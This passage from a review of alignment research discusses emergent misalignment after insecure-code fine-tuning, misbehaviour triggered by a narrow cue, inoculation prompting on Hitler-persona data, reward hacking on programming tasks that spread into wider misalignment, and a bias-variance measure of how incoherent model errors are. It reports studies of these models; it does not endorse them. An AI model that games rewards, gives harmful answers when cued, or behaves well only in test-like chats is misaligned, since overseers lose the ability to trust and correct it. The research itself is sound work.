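However, the exception is unusually broad. After the Python instruction, the model gave harmful answers on many subjects, as well as writing insecure code. Albright and Hayes's rules each have a context and a change, and here the context is narrow while the change is wide. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas". Analogy could also explain when the bad behaviour appears, since a question about a fishing trip resembles the fish recipes. Asking the model questions that mention water in other ways, such as swimming pools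 or rivers, could show whether the effect depends on one cue or fades gradually as the resemblance weakens.

Training on ordinary chats after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the Python instruction. The simple learning rule doesn't predict such a large drop, because the chats did not contain that cue. So the misbehaviour that the cue triggered was less separate from the rest of the model's behaviour than the rule implies.

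A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour look requested, in the hope that the model will not show the behaviour without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler examples with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then tested the models with the unusual format from the original study. Without the instruction, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but with it they did so nearly 100% of the time. Some models also did so when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models had evidently learned to respond partly to the words of the instruction, regardless of their meaning. Results also varied greatly between seeds. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others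 did so 90% of the time.

Such cues make many experiments on generalization harder to interpret. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that, across seven set-ups, a method can seem to stop a trait from spreading when the model has only learned to show the trait in response to some feature of the training examples that is missing from the test. Kutasov and colleagues' broader audit makes this explanation less likely for the advice data, but they accept that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

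The problem also occurs outside artificial fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training based on chats removed the misalignment from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude 4, but they think that model fell back on behaviour from pretraining, whereas MacDiarmid's models had learned their bad behaviour in later training. A test that finds good behaviour in chats and bad behaviour elsewhere cannot by itself show whether the bad behaviour came from pretraining or from later training.

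Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that such training usually produces a list or a default with exceptions. The success of the advice data is compatible with this, because Kutasov and colleagues found that data only after trying many alternatives. But a coherent character that few situations bring out could also produce changes only in narrow contexts. To distinguish such a character from a list of separate habits, researchers could check whether several unrelated traits change together in a context where the training worked.

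### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An average rate also hides how a model's errors are distributed. A model that misbehaves in 20% of tests may fail in the same fifth of the situations every time, or it may fail occasionally in all of them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times. They divide its error into a consistent part, the bias, and an inconsistent part, the variance:

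error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model fails a task with probability p, and we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The average outcome is p, so the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. A model that fails each of ten tasks 20% of the time has an incoherence of 0.8. A model that always fails two of the ten and always passes the rest has the same error rate but an incoherence of 0.

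Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent.

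In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

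Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their results count against the idea that one compact wrong goal explains most of these models' errors. But most of the tasks had a correct answer that training had rewarded, and wrong answers to science questions are weak evidence about a model's values. The researchers also warn that bias could come to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. An agent with a firm goal can also fail inconsistently because the task is hard, just as a person who always wants to win at chess loses in different ways.

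Low incoherence would not prove that a model has a single goal either. A model that always fails the same two tasks out of ten could have a wrong goal that matters only in those two, or a list of heuristics with two bad entries. Repeating a task shows how consistently a model responds to it. To test whether one goal connects the responses, experimenters have to change the situation, as in the storage agent's test cases. The measure also doesn't capture differences between training runs, because Hägele and colleagues resampled answers from fixed models. Another seed might have produced a model with different errors.
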